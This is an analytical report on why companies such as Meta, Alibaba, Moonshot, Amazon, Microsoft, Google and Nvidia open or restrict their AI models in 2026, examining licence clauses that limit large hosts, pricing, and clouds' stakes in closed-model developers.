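The timing of Meta's releases best fits the explanation that Meta keeps a strong model private because doing so is valuable. Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 only when it had something better to offer, and it kept Muse Wonder private. It could have made the same choices out of concern for security, as Wang's explanation suggests, because a more capable model is both more valuable and more dangerous in the wrong hands. Meta's choices so far don't show which motive drove them. It would be easier to tell if competitors released open models as capable as Muse Wonder. Wonder would then be worth much less as a private model, and publishing it would add less danger, but a company mainly worried about security might still refuse to release it.

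### Core product or distance from the frontier?

What a company sells helps explain its general approach to models. Nvidia publishes the most and sells the product that nearly every model needs. But a company's core product can't explain why it changes course. Alibaba was selling cloud computing both in August 2026, when it opened a flagship model, and in November, when it closed the next one. Meta was selling advertising both when it opened Llama and when it closed Muse Spark.

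Some companies also release their best models openly without selling a significant complement. Moonshot has no large cloud business, but it published Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. The argument doesn't predict this, so an open release by a cloud company isn't good evidence that it is trying to commoditize a complement.

Meta seems to have become less open as its own models approached the frontier. Google follows the same pattern, giving away Gemma and charging for Gemini. Alibaba fits less well, because it closed some flagships in 2025 and then opened a stronger one in 2026, and Moonshot doesn't fit at all. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models were not among the most capable available, so they don't show whether Nvidia would give away a model that customers would pay a lot for.

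The economics suggest that a company's decision to publish a model depends on how much income it would give up, and so on how much better the model is than the free alternatives. A model that is no better can't earn much, so its developer loses little by giving it away and may gain users or goodwill. A better model can earn a margin. This is why, in the worked example, a cloud provider that owned the model firm and faced strong competition in computing did better by charging for the model.

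Alibaba's low price for Qwen4-Max suggests that it is more likely trying to keep the computing on its own cloud than to earn a large margin on the model. If Alibaba publishes the weights after releasing a stronger successor, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, it was probably keeping them closed to protect a temporary lead. If it still keeps them closed, it probably wants the hosting revenue.

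## Who may sell access to an open model, and on what terms?

Who may sell access to an open model, and on what terms, depends on its licence. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo are all free to download. Any company may sell access to V4-Pro and keep all the revenue, but a large cloud provider needs Moonshot's agreement before it sells access to Kimi K3, and Amazon's before it sells access to Ergo.

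### Permissive licences

DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice, so a cloud provider can host the model without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek has to make its money by hosting the model itself, and Zhou thinks it could raise its prices in August because it runs the model more cheaply than other hosts can.

A permissive licence can let cloud providers offer a developer's models even when a competitor has an exclusive contract with that developer. Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI and had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's API, the connection through which other software uses its models, on a cloud platform. But in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence. GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft's exclusive rights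 did not cover these models. Any cloud provider could therefore offer them, and Amazon did so immediately.

Nvidia sets no revenue limit for companies that host its Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026). This suits Nvidia because it hopes to sell chips to all of them. By contrast, a developer that makes its money by hosting its own model competes with every other host. In July 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs suggested that Chinese developers could start charging cloud companies to host their open models, as Dina reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (2026). The day before, Moonshot had published a licence that made this possible.

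### The Kimi K3 clause

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Anyone may download and change the model, and most companies may use it commercially without asking. The main restriction, which Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), applies to a company that meets two conditions:

1. The company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means that it sells other people the use of models.
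2. The company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

A company that meets both conditions must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Zhou reports that the licence exempts internal use.

The second condition counts all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Zhou gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, which needs no agreement even if every dollar comes from K3. A cloud company with revenue of $10 billion needs one before it sells its first K3 token. AWS takes in $20 million about every hour, and it could not avoid the clause by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary, because the subsidiary would have to count its affiliates' revenue too. A large manufacturer that uses K3 to design its products is unaffected, provided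 no company in its group sells access to models.

The threshold creates a problem for a growing start-up. Suppose that all its revenue comes from K3 and that Moonshot charges it 30 percent, the highest share it has reportedly sought from large clouds. With revenue of $19 million, the start-up keeps everything. With $21 million, it pays Moonshot $6.3 million and keeps $14.7 million. It needs revenue of more than $27 million to keep $19 million again. A start-up in this position might prefer to stop growing or move some customers to another model.

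The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Independent hosts in China are smaller. Zhou cites a prospectus showing that SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China, the clause mostly affects large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Both are investors in Moonshot, according to Fortune (2026), so they would be paying a company they partly own.

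Moonshot's earlier terms were much looser. In July 2025, it asked only that companies display the name Kimi K2 in products that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. For K3, Moonshot lowered the revenue threshold from $20 million a month to $20 million a year, counted the whole corporate group's revenue, and asked for a contract.

Seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter the day its weights were released, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Sellers of a freely licensed model would normally undercut each other. First-day prices are weak evidence that K3's licence prevented this, since the hosts may have copied Moonshot's price until they knew what the model cost to run.

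### Where other developers draw the line

Alibaba set a higher threshold, $50 million a year, for Qwen3.8-Max. A hosting company with revenue of $30 million could therefore sell access to Qwen3.8-Max without a contract but would need one for K3. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, loosened its terms by adopting a similar clause. It had banned all commercial use of M2.7, but its licence for M3 sets a revenue threshold of $20 million.

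| Model | Developer's main business | Revenue above which a host needs an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AI models | No threshold |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | Chips | No threshold |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | AI models | $10 billion |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Online shopping and cloud computing | $50 million |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | AI models | $20 million |
| MiniMax M3 | AI models | $20 million |
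| Amazon Ergo | Online shopping and cloud computing | $20 million |

Z.ai's condition affects only the largest companies. Z.ai also publishes a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, and Alibaba publishes the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0. Zhou sees a pattern of developers using small models to attract users and restricting only their best ones. Developers also lose little by leaving small models unrestricted, because many customers can run them without paying a host.

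Developers that mainly sell models appear at both ends of the table, so a company's main business does not determine its terms. Both cloud companies restrict other hosts, which is more surprising because, under the "commoditize your complement" argument, cloud companies should want cheap models everywhere.

### What Moonshot wants from the large clouds

In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that Moonshot was asking for up to 30 percent of the clouds' revenue from K3-related services. The companies had not reached an agreement, and US policy and concerns about data were possible obstacles.

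Moonshot has had more success with smaller companies. The Chinese IT firm Chinasoft International said in July that it had agreed to share revenue with Moonshot, according to the magazine Outlook Business, and Zhou mentions talks with DigitalOcean. But Zhou wrote in late August that no published accounts yet showed significant income from such deals. Amazon was selling Moonshot models on Bedrock by October, but it may not have accepted Moonshot's terms for K3, because it could host K2 under the older licence.

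A share of revenue is harder to define than a flat fee. If Microsoft offered K3 in a subscription alongside other models, the two companies would have to decide how much of each payment to attribute to K3. Moonshot would also need a way to check the token counts Microsoft reported, and customers might object to a Chinese company seeing detailed records of their use.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few customers to run it on their own machines, so Moonshot depends on large clouds to reach businesses. The clouds need Moonshot's permission to sell K3, but they can sell other models instead. At Moonshot's own price, a 30 percent share would be $4.50 per million output tokens, about five times the full July price of DeepSeek V4's output, $0.87. DeepSeek charges hosts nothing.

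In the worked example, if K3 were the only model available, customers would bear the whole cost of a 30 percent revenue share. If many competing clouds all had to give Moonshot that share, they would need to raise their price from 20 to 28.6 to cover their costs. Sales would fall from 80 units to 71.4, Moonshot would earn 612, and the clouds would still make no profit.

A monopoly cloud would raise its price much less, from 60 to 64.3, because it already charges the price that maximizes its profit. Its profit would fall from 1,600 to 893, and Moonshot would earn 689. A cloud with market power therefore has far more reason to resist Moonshot's terms than clouds in fierce competition do, as long as all the competing clouds have to pay. Small hosts below the threshold do not pay, so they could undercut everyone else until they reached it.

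### Why Amazon wrote a similar clause

Amazon released Ergo under its own licence four months after Moonshot released K3. The licence, as quoted by AI Founders, requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service business" to have "a separate written agreement with Amazon" if its group's gross revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes the same condition. As Cornelißen notes in *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not just what it earns from Ergo.

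Amazon uses the same test and threshold as Moonshot, but its requirement is somewhat narrower. A company needs the agreement only before it sells access to Ergo or a customised version, whereas Moonshot's wording covers commercial use in general.

The clause does not affect companies that only build Ergo into their own products, as in Cornelißen's example of a support chat inside a company's own software. Other cases are less clear, such as a chatbot whose only feature is conversation. Amazon's definition of "Model as a Service" covers a business that lets outsiders control a model's inputs and receive its outputs, which could describe such a chatbot.

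Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights" and says open weights put customers in control of their AI, which is true of customers who run the model themselves. Those who want someone else to run it have less choice, which matters particularly in Europe. Amazon does not offer Ergo with a guarantee that processing will stay in the European Union. A business that needs this guarantee has to find a European host or run Ergo itself. Even the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs a server with about eight Nvidia H200 chips. Only small hosts can offer Ergo without signing an agreement with Amazon.

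Within two days of the release, six other companies, most of them small, were offering Ergo through OpenRouter. By 4 December no large host had publicly announced an agreement with Amazon, according to AI Founders.

Amazon restricts large hosts, although the simplest form of the "commoditize your complement" argument implies that it should welcome every host that makes Ergo cheaper. Without the restriction, customers might rent the computing from Microsoft or Google. In the worked example, a free model was worth nothing to a cloud that competed with many others on equal terms. Restricting large hosts moves Amazon closer to the position of the monopoly cloud in that example.

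Other clouds sell other open models, which limits what Amazon can charge for Ergo. Suppose the computing for any open model costs 20 per unit, and customers value a unit of Ergo at 5 more than the best alternative. If every cloud could host Ergo, its price would fall to 20 and Amazon would make no profit. If only Amazon could host it, Amazon could charge 25, sell 75 units and make a profit of 375.

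That profit depends on customers preferring Ergo to what other clouds offer. Ergo scores 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on an index of model ability from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which AI Founders cites. Ergo's advantages are its price and its speed on Amazon's own chips, and that speed would favour Amazon even without the clause.

Ergo is cheap, but it is not a commodity in the usual sense, because buyers can't choose among many large, interchangeable sellers. The clause fits the claim that a cloud company wants models to be cheap on its own machines, and it is evidence against the broader claim that cloud companies want models to be cheap wherever they run. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max but charge little for it also fits the narrower claim.

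The clause still leaves competitors some room. The writer Julien Simon, quoted in AI Founders, calls it "a revenue gate, not a ban". Another cloud can apparently rent a plain server to a customer who installs Ergo on it, because the cloud is then selling access to a machine, not a model. Amazon could also let large hosts sell Ergo on generous terms, which would fit the simple argument better. Amazon may have more reason to do this from 2027, when it plans to sell its Trainium3 chips outside its own cloud. If a competing host bought those chips to run Ergo, Amazon would profit from that host's growth, much as Nvidia does now.

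Ergo may also help Amazon in its talks with Moonshot. A cloud provider with a strong model of its own can more easily refuse to pay 30 percent for someone else's, even if many customers would prefer K3.

### How open should a developer be?

Moonshot and Amazon published their models' weights but restricted who could sell access to the models. Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie study a related choice in the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, the paper mentioned earlier about a developer that will face a new competitor.

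Their economic model has two periods. In the first, the developer sells access to one customer, which adapts the AI model and builds an application on it. The developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to make the AI model. Openness includes the information, tools and rights that make an AI model easier to adapt, so a more open one gets more use. In the second period, a competitor offers another AI model at the low fee, and the customer can switch.

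Whether the customer switches depends on whether its own experience with the first model outweighs the published knowledge that it can reuse with the competitor's. Let *Q* be the amount of use in the first period, η the developer's openness, and *k* the strength of learning from use. The customer stays if

*kQ* ≥ η

The developer can therefore keep the customer either by publishing less or by getting it to use the model more. This leaves three strategies that can be the most profitable:

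- **Harvest:** The developer charges the high fee, makes the model fully open and accepts that the customer will leave.
- **Defend:** It charges the high fee but limits openness enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** It charges the low fee, so the customer uses the model more and learns more. The developer can then be more open than under Defend without losing the customer.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, in which the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5 and full openness is 1.5. The middle three columns show the developer's total profit.

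| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 (Harvest) |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 (Defend) |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | 1.41 (Dominate) |

When customers learn little from using the model, keeping them would cost the developer too much income in the first period, so it makes the model fully open and lets them leave. When customers learn somewhat more, the income from those who stay makes restricting openness worthwhile. When they learn more still, the developer gains more by cutting its fee to encourage use, and it can make the model almost fully open again.

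A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. In the last row of the table, such a law would prevent the developer from keeping the customer, so the developer would switch to Harvest and raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use would fall from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the model was more open. The combined benefit to both developers, the customer and its users would fall by about 3 percent. At a *k* of 0.25, however, the same law would raise the combined benefit. The backfire effect can also disappear if customers can reuse some of their experience with a competitor's model.

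The three strategies are hard to recognise in practice. Xu and colleagues warn that a developer with low fees, a fairly open model and loyal customers may not be following the Dominate strategy, since a better model or good marketing could produce the same pattern.

The paper also omits the main concern behind the hosting clauses, which is that other companies may host the same weights. Its developer sells hosted access to its own model, as Alibaba does with Qwen, and the only competitor sells a different model. The paper treats openness as a single number, which can't represent a licence like Moonshot's that gives most users broad rights but withholds one right from large hosts. It also assumes that the two models are equally capable, and leaves out development costs and any income from complements such as computing.

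Income from computing could change the developer's choice in either direction. Suppose the developer is a cloud company that also earns 1 on the computing behind each unit of use, without changing what the customer pays, and that *k* is 0.20. If the customer keeps renting computing from the same cloud after switching models, Harvest yields 25.0, Dominate 21.5 and Defend 17.1, so the cloud would choose Harvest and make its model fully open. If the customer takes its computing elsewhere, Harvest yields only 10.9 and the other two yield the same as before, so the cloud would choose Dominate, with a low fee and limited openness.

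Amazon sells many competing models on Bedrock, so a customer can stop using Ergo and still pay Amazon for computing. Amazon loses more if the customer keeps using Ergo but pays another cloud to host it. Amazon can use the hosting clause to prevent that.

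## Do other motives explain the same behaviour better?

Other motives mostly explain Microsoft's and Google's behaviour better. Microsoft's cheap models make most sense as a way to spend less on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and ordinary competition accounts for most of the price cuts. The "commoditize your complement" argument is a better fit for Amazon's Ergo. But Amazon has also put billions of dollars into developers of expensive closed models, which one would not expect from the argument.

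Several motives could lead a company to offer a cheap model, so we can't infer the motive from a low price. Different motives would lead the company to make different choices about whether to release the weights, who may run them, and whether to invest in closed models as well.

### Microsoft's own AI bills

Microsoft both buys and sells AI models. Customers mostly pay for products such as Copilot by subscription, so Microsoft bears the cost of the tokens those products use. At July 2026 list prices, the programming job from earlier sections, with 100,000 tokens read and 10,000 written, cost $1.50 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The same job costs 7.5 cents at MAI Code 2's introductory price. For a subscriber who ran it 20 times a month, the total would be $30 with Fable 5 or $1.50 with MAI Code 2, although Microsoft may not pay list prices.

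Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has called Anthropic very expensive and said Microsoft wants to reduce and eventually end its spending on Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. By July 2026 Microsoft was sending some requests from Excel and Outlook to its own models. Chief executive Satya Nadella called the early results promising. *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic* reports that Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next.

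A company that wanted to cut its own bills would train inexpensive models for routine work and use them in its own products, but it would have no reason to publish the weights. Microsoft's behaviour closely matches this, so cost-cutting explains it better than a desire to spread cheap models everywhere in order to sell more computing.

The savings were still small in July. InternetUA puts the number of redirected requests at tens of thousands a week, a small part of Microsoft's total. If 50,000 requests a week were each as large as the programming job and saved $1.43, Microsoft would save less than $4 million a year, which would not pay for a model with a trillion parameters. The cost-saving explanation works only if Microsoft expects to redirect far more requests.

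### Bargaining with OpenAI and Anthropic

*Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the same move as cost-cutting, while *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to depend less on partners. Microsoft has good reason to want more independence. About 70 percent of its AI revenue depends on OpenAI, according to an analysis reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

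Microsoft also lost an advantage in April 2026, when it and OpenAI amended their agreement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. Other clouds can therefore offer the models that used to set Microsoft apart. But the licence makes it hard for OpenAI to cut Microsoft off, so Microsoft probably needs its own models more for bargaining with Anthropic than with OpenAI.

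A company that wants leverage over its suppliers needs a believable alternative, which it can advertise while still buying from them. Microsoft did this in November by naming OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its price comparisons. Contract prices are private, so outsiders can't see whether either supplier has offered better terms.

This motive overlaps with Branwen's defensive version of the argument, in which a company supports alternatives so that no supplier can dictate prices. A private discount would satisfy a company that wanted only leverage, but a company trying to commoditize its complement needs its customers to pay less too, because they will buy the extra computing. Microsoft's low public prices pass some of the savings to customers, but any new seller of models might charge low prices to win business.

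The clouds have other leverage over Anthropic, because they rent it computing and sell its models to their own customers. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the clouds might put their own computing needs first, and that they could see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Amazon therefore had little need to train a model with 1.1 trillion parameters just for bargaining power.

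### Filling Amazon's chips

Amazon needs customers for its Trainium chips, and a free model that runs unusually fast on them gives businesses a reason to try the chips. This could explain why Amazon developed Ergo and its chips together, and why it plans to offer its fastest system for other companies' models. This motive is a narrower form of the complement argument, in which Amazon wants to sell its own chips rather than computing in general.

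Closed models can use up those chips' capacity too. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, measured by the electricity the machines draw, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that Amazon expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of its two latest Trainium generations running by the end of 2026, about half of OpenAI's planned order.

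Amazon could therefore have pursued chip sales without publishing any weights. Publishing them partly works against that aim, because a customer can run Ergo on Nvidia's chips. The wish to sell chips explains Ergo's speed on Trainium better than it explains why Amazon lets anyone download the model.

### Control, and an American supplier

Matt Wood of AWS told Fried that businesses increasingly want to adapt models with their own data and run them wherever they choose. This demand would explain why Ergo's licence lets a business run the model on its own servers for free but restricts large companies that want to resell it. It would also explain why Microsoft offers some large customers the weights of its MAI models under a commercial agreement. Those customers get more control, although the models are not public and may not be cheap.

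A wish for control does not explain Ergo's low price on Amazon's own service, where Amazon runs the model. Customers also don't always give control as their reason for switching. IEEE Techblog's *Cheap Chinese AI Models* reports that Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, moved many daily tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it "snappier", and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Two examples can't show what most customers want, but a cheap closed model could also offer these advantages.

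Wood's other explanation was that customers lacked a capable open model from a trusted American company. The dates only partly support this. Amazon began building the production line behind Ergo in about January 2026, half a year before Moonshot released K3 and before the reports of a possible US ban on Chinese models. Those events can't have prompted the project, though they may have influenced the decision to publish the weights. By the time Ergo came out, American customers could also choose open models from Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection, as Fried notes, so the gap had narrowed.

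Supplying an American model can also protect computing sales. In a Barron's extract published by IEEE Techblog, analysts warn that US restrictions on Chinese models could reduce the revenue of American clouds that host them. A cloud with a good American substitute would lose less. For a cloud company, the motive of supplying an American model therefore supports the complement argument as much as it competes with it. This motive doesn't explain why Alibaba behaved in much the same way in China.

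### Price cuts that need no strategy

AI model prices would have fallen even if no cloud company had thought about complements. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and competition between sellers of similar models forces them to pass some of the savings on to customers.

If a motive unrelated to cloud sales fully explains the price cuts, companies without clouds should cut their prices as readily as companies with them, and they do. DeepSeek, which has no cloud, started China's price war in 2024, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent in 2026. Alibaba's 2024 price cuts on cloud products also support this explanation, because a company following the complement strategy would have tried to keep its computing prices up.

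Competition also explains Ergo's price fairly well. Stronger open models were already available when Amazon released Ergo, so Amazon could not have charged much for it. But competition alone does not explain why Amazon paid to train another open model when it could already host so many, or why it then restricted large competing hosts. Amazon's business of selling computing helps explain both choices.

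### What the clouds earn from closed models

The strongest evidence against the argument is that hyperscalers make money from closed models. They own stakes in the companies that develop these models, rent computing power to those companies, and take a share of their sales.

| Cloud and developer | Stake | Value of stake | Computing the developer has agreed to buy | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
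| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% (March 2026) | About $228 billion | $250 billion | 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | About $161 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | A fee on sales through AWS |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | About $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | A fee on sales through Google Cloud |

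The Anthropic figures come from Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus and use the offer price of $83 a share. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, and at that price their combined paper gain was roughly $260 billion. Neither company has a vote. Converting all of its notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 percent, but a cap on its ownership currently prevents that.

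A post on bubbles.town cites a company filing for Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI. Parameter bases its value for the stake on OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, which valued the company at $852 billion. TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports the revenue share, and the size of the cap is secret. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) describes the $250 billion of computing as additional purchases from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

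The companies also invest across these lines. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Microsoft owns part of Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in a single quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. It bought more shares when Anthropic went public.

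OpenAI is already one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including its revenue-share payments. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts the figure for the next three months at $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than either Xbox or the search and advertising business brought in. Microsoft does not disclose how much of this is profit.

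Selling Claude has become a bigger business for the clouds. Sales through their marketplaces rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The fees Anthropic paid for this and similar distribution grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If the fee is a percentage of the price, a cloud earns more per token when Claude's price is higher.

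### Are the stakes large enough to change a cloud's interests?

In the earlier example where competition limits the cloud's margin to 10, a cloud does better with an expensive model once it owns more than 28.6 percent of the model's developer. All three stakes in the table are smaller, so on this comparison each cloud should still prefer models to be free.

Small changes to the example reverse that result. In the example, a single cloud kept the whole gain from a free model. A cloud with 40 percent of the computing market would gain only 140, while the model firm would lose 1,225. The threshold would then fall to 11.4 percent, which is below both Amazon's and Google's stakes. If the free model also raised the cloud's market share to 50 percent, the cloud would gain 210 and the threshold would be 17.1 percent. Amazon's current stake is below that, but would be above it if all its notes converted.

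On these numbers, a company in Amazon's position should support a free model that draws customers to its own cloud and oppose one that helps all clouds equally. Ergo's hosting clause has roughly that effect.

The revenue share changes the result for Microsoft. The model firm in the example has no running costs, so 20 percent of its revenue is also 20 percent of its profit. A cloud in Microsoft's position would collect that 20 percent and then 27 percent of the remaining 80, for a total of 41.6 percent of the profit. It would earn about 860 when the model was expensive and 700 when it was free. The cap on the revenue share weakens this effect, because once OpenAI is certain to reach it, higher revenue at OpenAI no longer increases what Microsoft receives from the share.

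The comparison is only suggestive for three other reasons. With a different demand curve, even a cloud that owned 90 percent of the model firm would prefer a free model. The example also assumes that the free model replaces the paid one completely, whereas Ergo is far behind Claude on difficult work. Finally, DeepSeek and Moonshot have already published strong models, which reduce the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic whatever Amazon does. Amazon therefore needs to count only the further loss that Ergo causes, which may be small.

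Still, a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value from the offer price would cost Amazon about $16 billion on paper, nearly as much as AWS's operating income for a quarter. Amazon's managers would see the loss in their results. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic accounted for most of the $62.9 billion that Amazon gained on private investments between January and September 2026. Microsoft's accounts are less sensitive to OpenAI's value. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) records the whole category of investments that includes OpenAI at $12.0 billion, a small fraction of what the OpenAI stake is worth.

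The computing contracts reduce the conflict for now, because Anthropic owes Amazon its $110 billion even if many customers leave Claude for Ergo. A cloud provider with a contract like this can gain from somewhat cheaper models but lose badly if they become so cheap that its largest customer fails.

### Could open models hurt the big clouds?

Some observers think cheap open models threaten hyperscalers more than they help them. IEEE Techblog argues that these models let work move from a few giant data centres to private clouds, regional providers and companies' own machines. Even where the work stays, the same equipment may process more tokens and earn less from them. Hyperscalers that bought chips, cooling and networks expecting high margins would then get a poor return.

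A cloud could lose revenue when a customer switches to a cheaper open model, as an example with invented numbers shows. A customer spends $100 on a closed model through a cloud, which keeps $20 as its fee and earns $40 from renting computing power to the model's developer. The customer then switches to an open model on the same cloud that costs a tenth as much per token. For the same usage, the cloud now takes in $10 instead of $60, so it needs to sell six times as many tokens to make up the difference.

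The cloud may not lose that much. If the open model needs less computing, switching to it frees chips that the cloud can rent to someone else while computing is scarce. Rising chip rents in November 2026 suggest it could do so easily. The worry becomes more serious if the companies now building data centres end up with more capacity than they can fill.

Large clouds also offer many models in one place, an advantage that cheap models do not remove. China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头"算账"* (2026) compares their catalogues to supermarkets. A business that can find most of the models it wants on one cloud has no need to move its data elsewhere, and it keeps buying storage, databases, networking and security there. Its staff have also already completed purchasing and security checks on that cloud.

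A model's size also affects how much business it brings to the big clouds. Small open models can move work off those clouds, as Gemma does when it runs on a phone. Customers will usually rent servers to run the largest models, though some will rent from smaller hosts. Ergo is very large, so it is less likely to take work away from Amazon's cloud. This may be one reason Amazon published a very large model while Google, which has a profitable closed model to protect, published small ones.

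A hyperscaler might also support open models because it fears them. It can't withdraw the weights that others have published, but it can host them and offer an open model of its own that runs best on its chips. Ergo could be such a defence. If so, Amazon is trying to limit a loss, whereas the companies Spolsky described were trying to make a gain. Amazon's public behaviour would look much the same under either motive.

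### Where the explanations lead to different behaviour

While it was developing Ergo, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, on top of an earlier $8 billion, as Anthropic announced. Amazon would have been unwise to buy a share of the future profits from models if it had been certain that they would soon earn nothing.

But Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with Anthropic's promise to spend far more than the amount invested on Amazon's computing, and the OpenAI deal followed the same pattern. Amazon sells computing in two ways: it pays closed developers to become large customers, and it offers an open model to customers who find closed ones too expensive. It therefore earns money whichever kind of model does better. This looks more like hedging than a plan to commoditize models, and hedging explains Amazon's overall behaviour better than any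 other single motive.

The clouds' treatment of competing hosts is also evidence about their motives. Amazon supplies software for running Ergo elsewhere but restricts large hosts. Microsoft has been less restrictive with its closed models, which it has offered or promised through outside hosts. When one of those hosts runs a model on its own machines, Microsoft earns money from the model and the host sells the computing. This is the opposite of what the complement argument implies, but it is what a company would do if it were building a model business or trying to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic wherever they sell.

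Google lets any competitor host Gemma and earns nothing directly when one does. Since Gemma can often run without the cloud, Google more likely publishes it to attract developers, support research and keep other companies' small models from becoming the standard.

Owning a stake in a closed developer does not seem to determine how open a cloud company is. Microsoft, which has the largest stake, has kept its main models closed, as the threshold would suggest. But Amazon published the largest open model among the three companies, even though it owns slightly more of Anthropic than Google does. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Google also has its own closed model to protect, not only its shares in Anthropic.

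### A verdict by company and by act

The table rates how well the "commoditize your complement" argument explains each act. "Well" means the argument explains details that the other motives don't. "Partly" means it fits, but another motive fits about as well or better.

| Company | Act | Does the argument explain it? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Publishing Ergo at a low price while restricting large hosts | Well | Customers' wish for control |
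| Amazon | Hosting other developers' open models | Partly | Customers ask for them |
| Amazon | Investing in Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Computing contracts and a share of the profits |
| Microsoft | Selling cheap closed models | Partly | Lower bills for its own products |
| Microsoft | Offering those models through outside hosts | No | Income from models |
| Microsoft | Hosting open models and leading the open-weights letter | Partly | Less dependence on OpenAI |
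| Google | Publishing Gemma | No | Attracting developers |
| Google | Cutting Gemini prices | No | Competition |
| Alibaba | Publishing Qwen models | Well | Reputation and users |
| Alibaba | Cutting model prices in 2024 | Partly | Price war |
| Alibaba | Keeping Qwen4-Max closed but cheap | Partly | Income from the model |
| Nvidia | Publishing Nemotron with its data and methods | Well | Learning what future chips need |
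| Meta | Publishing Llama and Muse Spark | Partly | Little income to lose |

Nvidia's rating is the most secure, because Nvidia gives away even the materials that would help others train competing models. Alibaba's is less secure because it rests partly on its chairman's explanation, and companies like to present their past decisions as strategy. The rating for Ergo is the easiest to dispute. It applies only to the narrower claim that Amazon wants models to be cheap on its own machines, and Ergo was only days old in early December 2026. The broader claim would gain support if Amazon gave large hosts easy terms, but if it charged them heavily, Ergo would start to look like an ordinary low-priced product.

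## Who pays for a model's safety when the model earns little?

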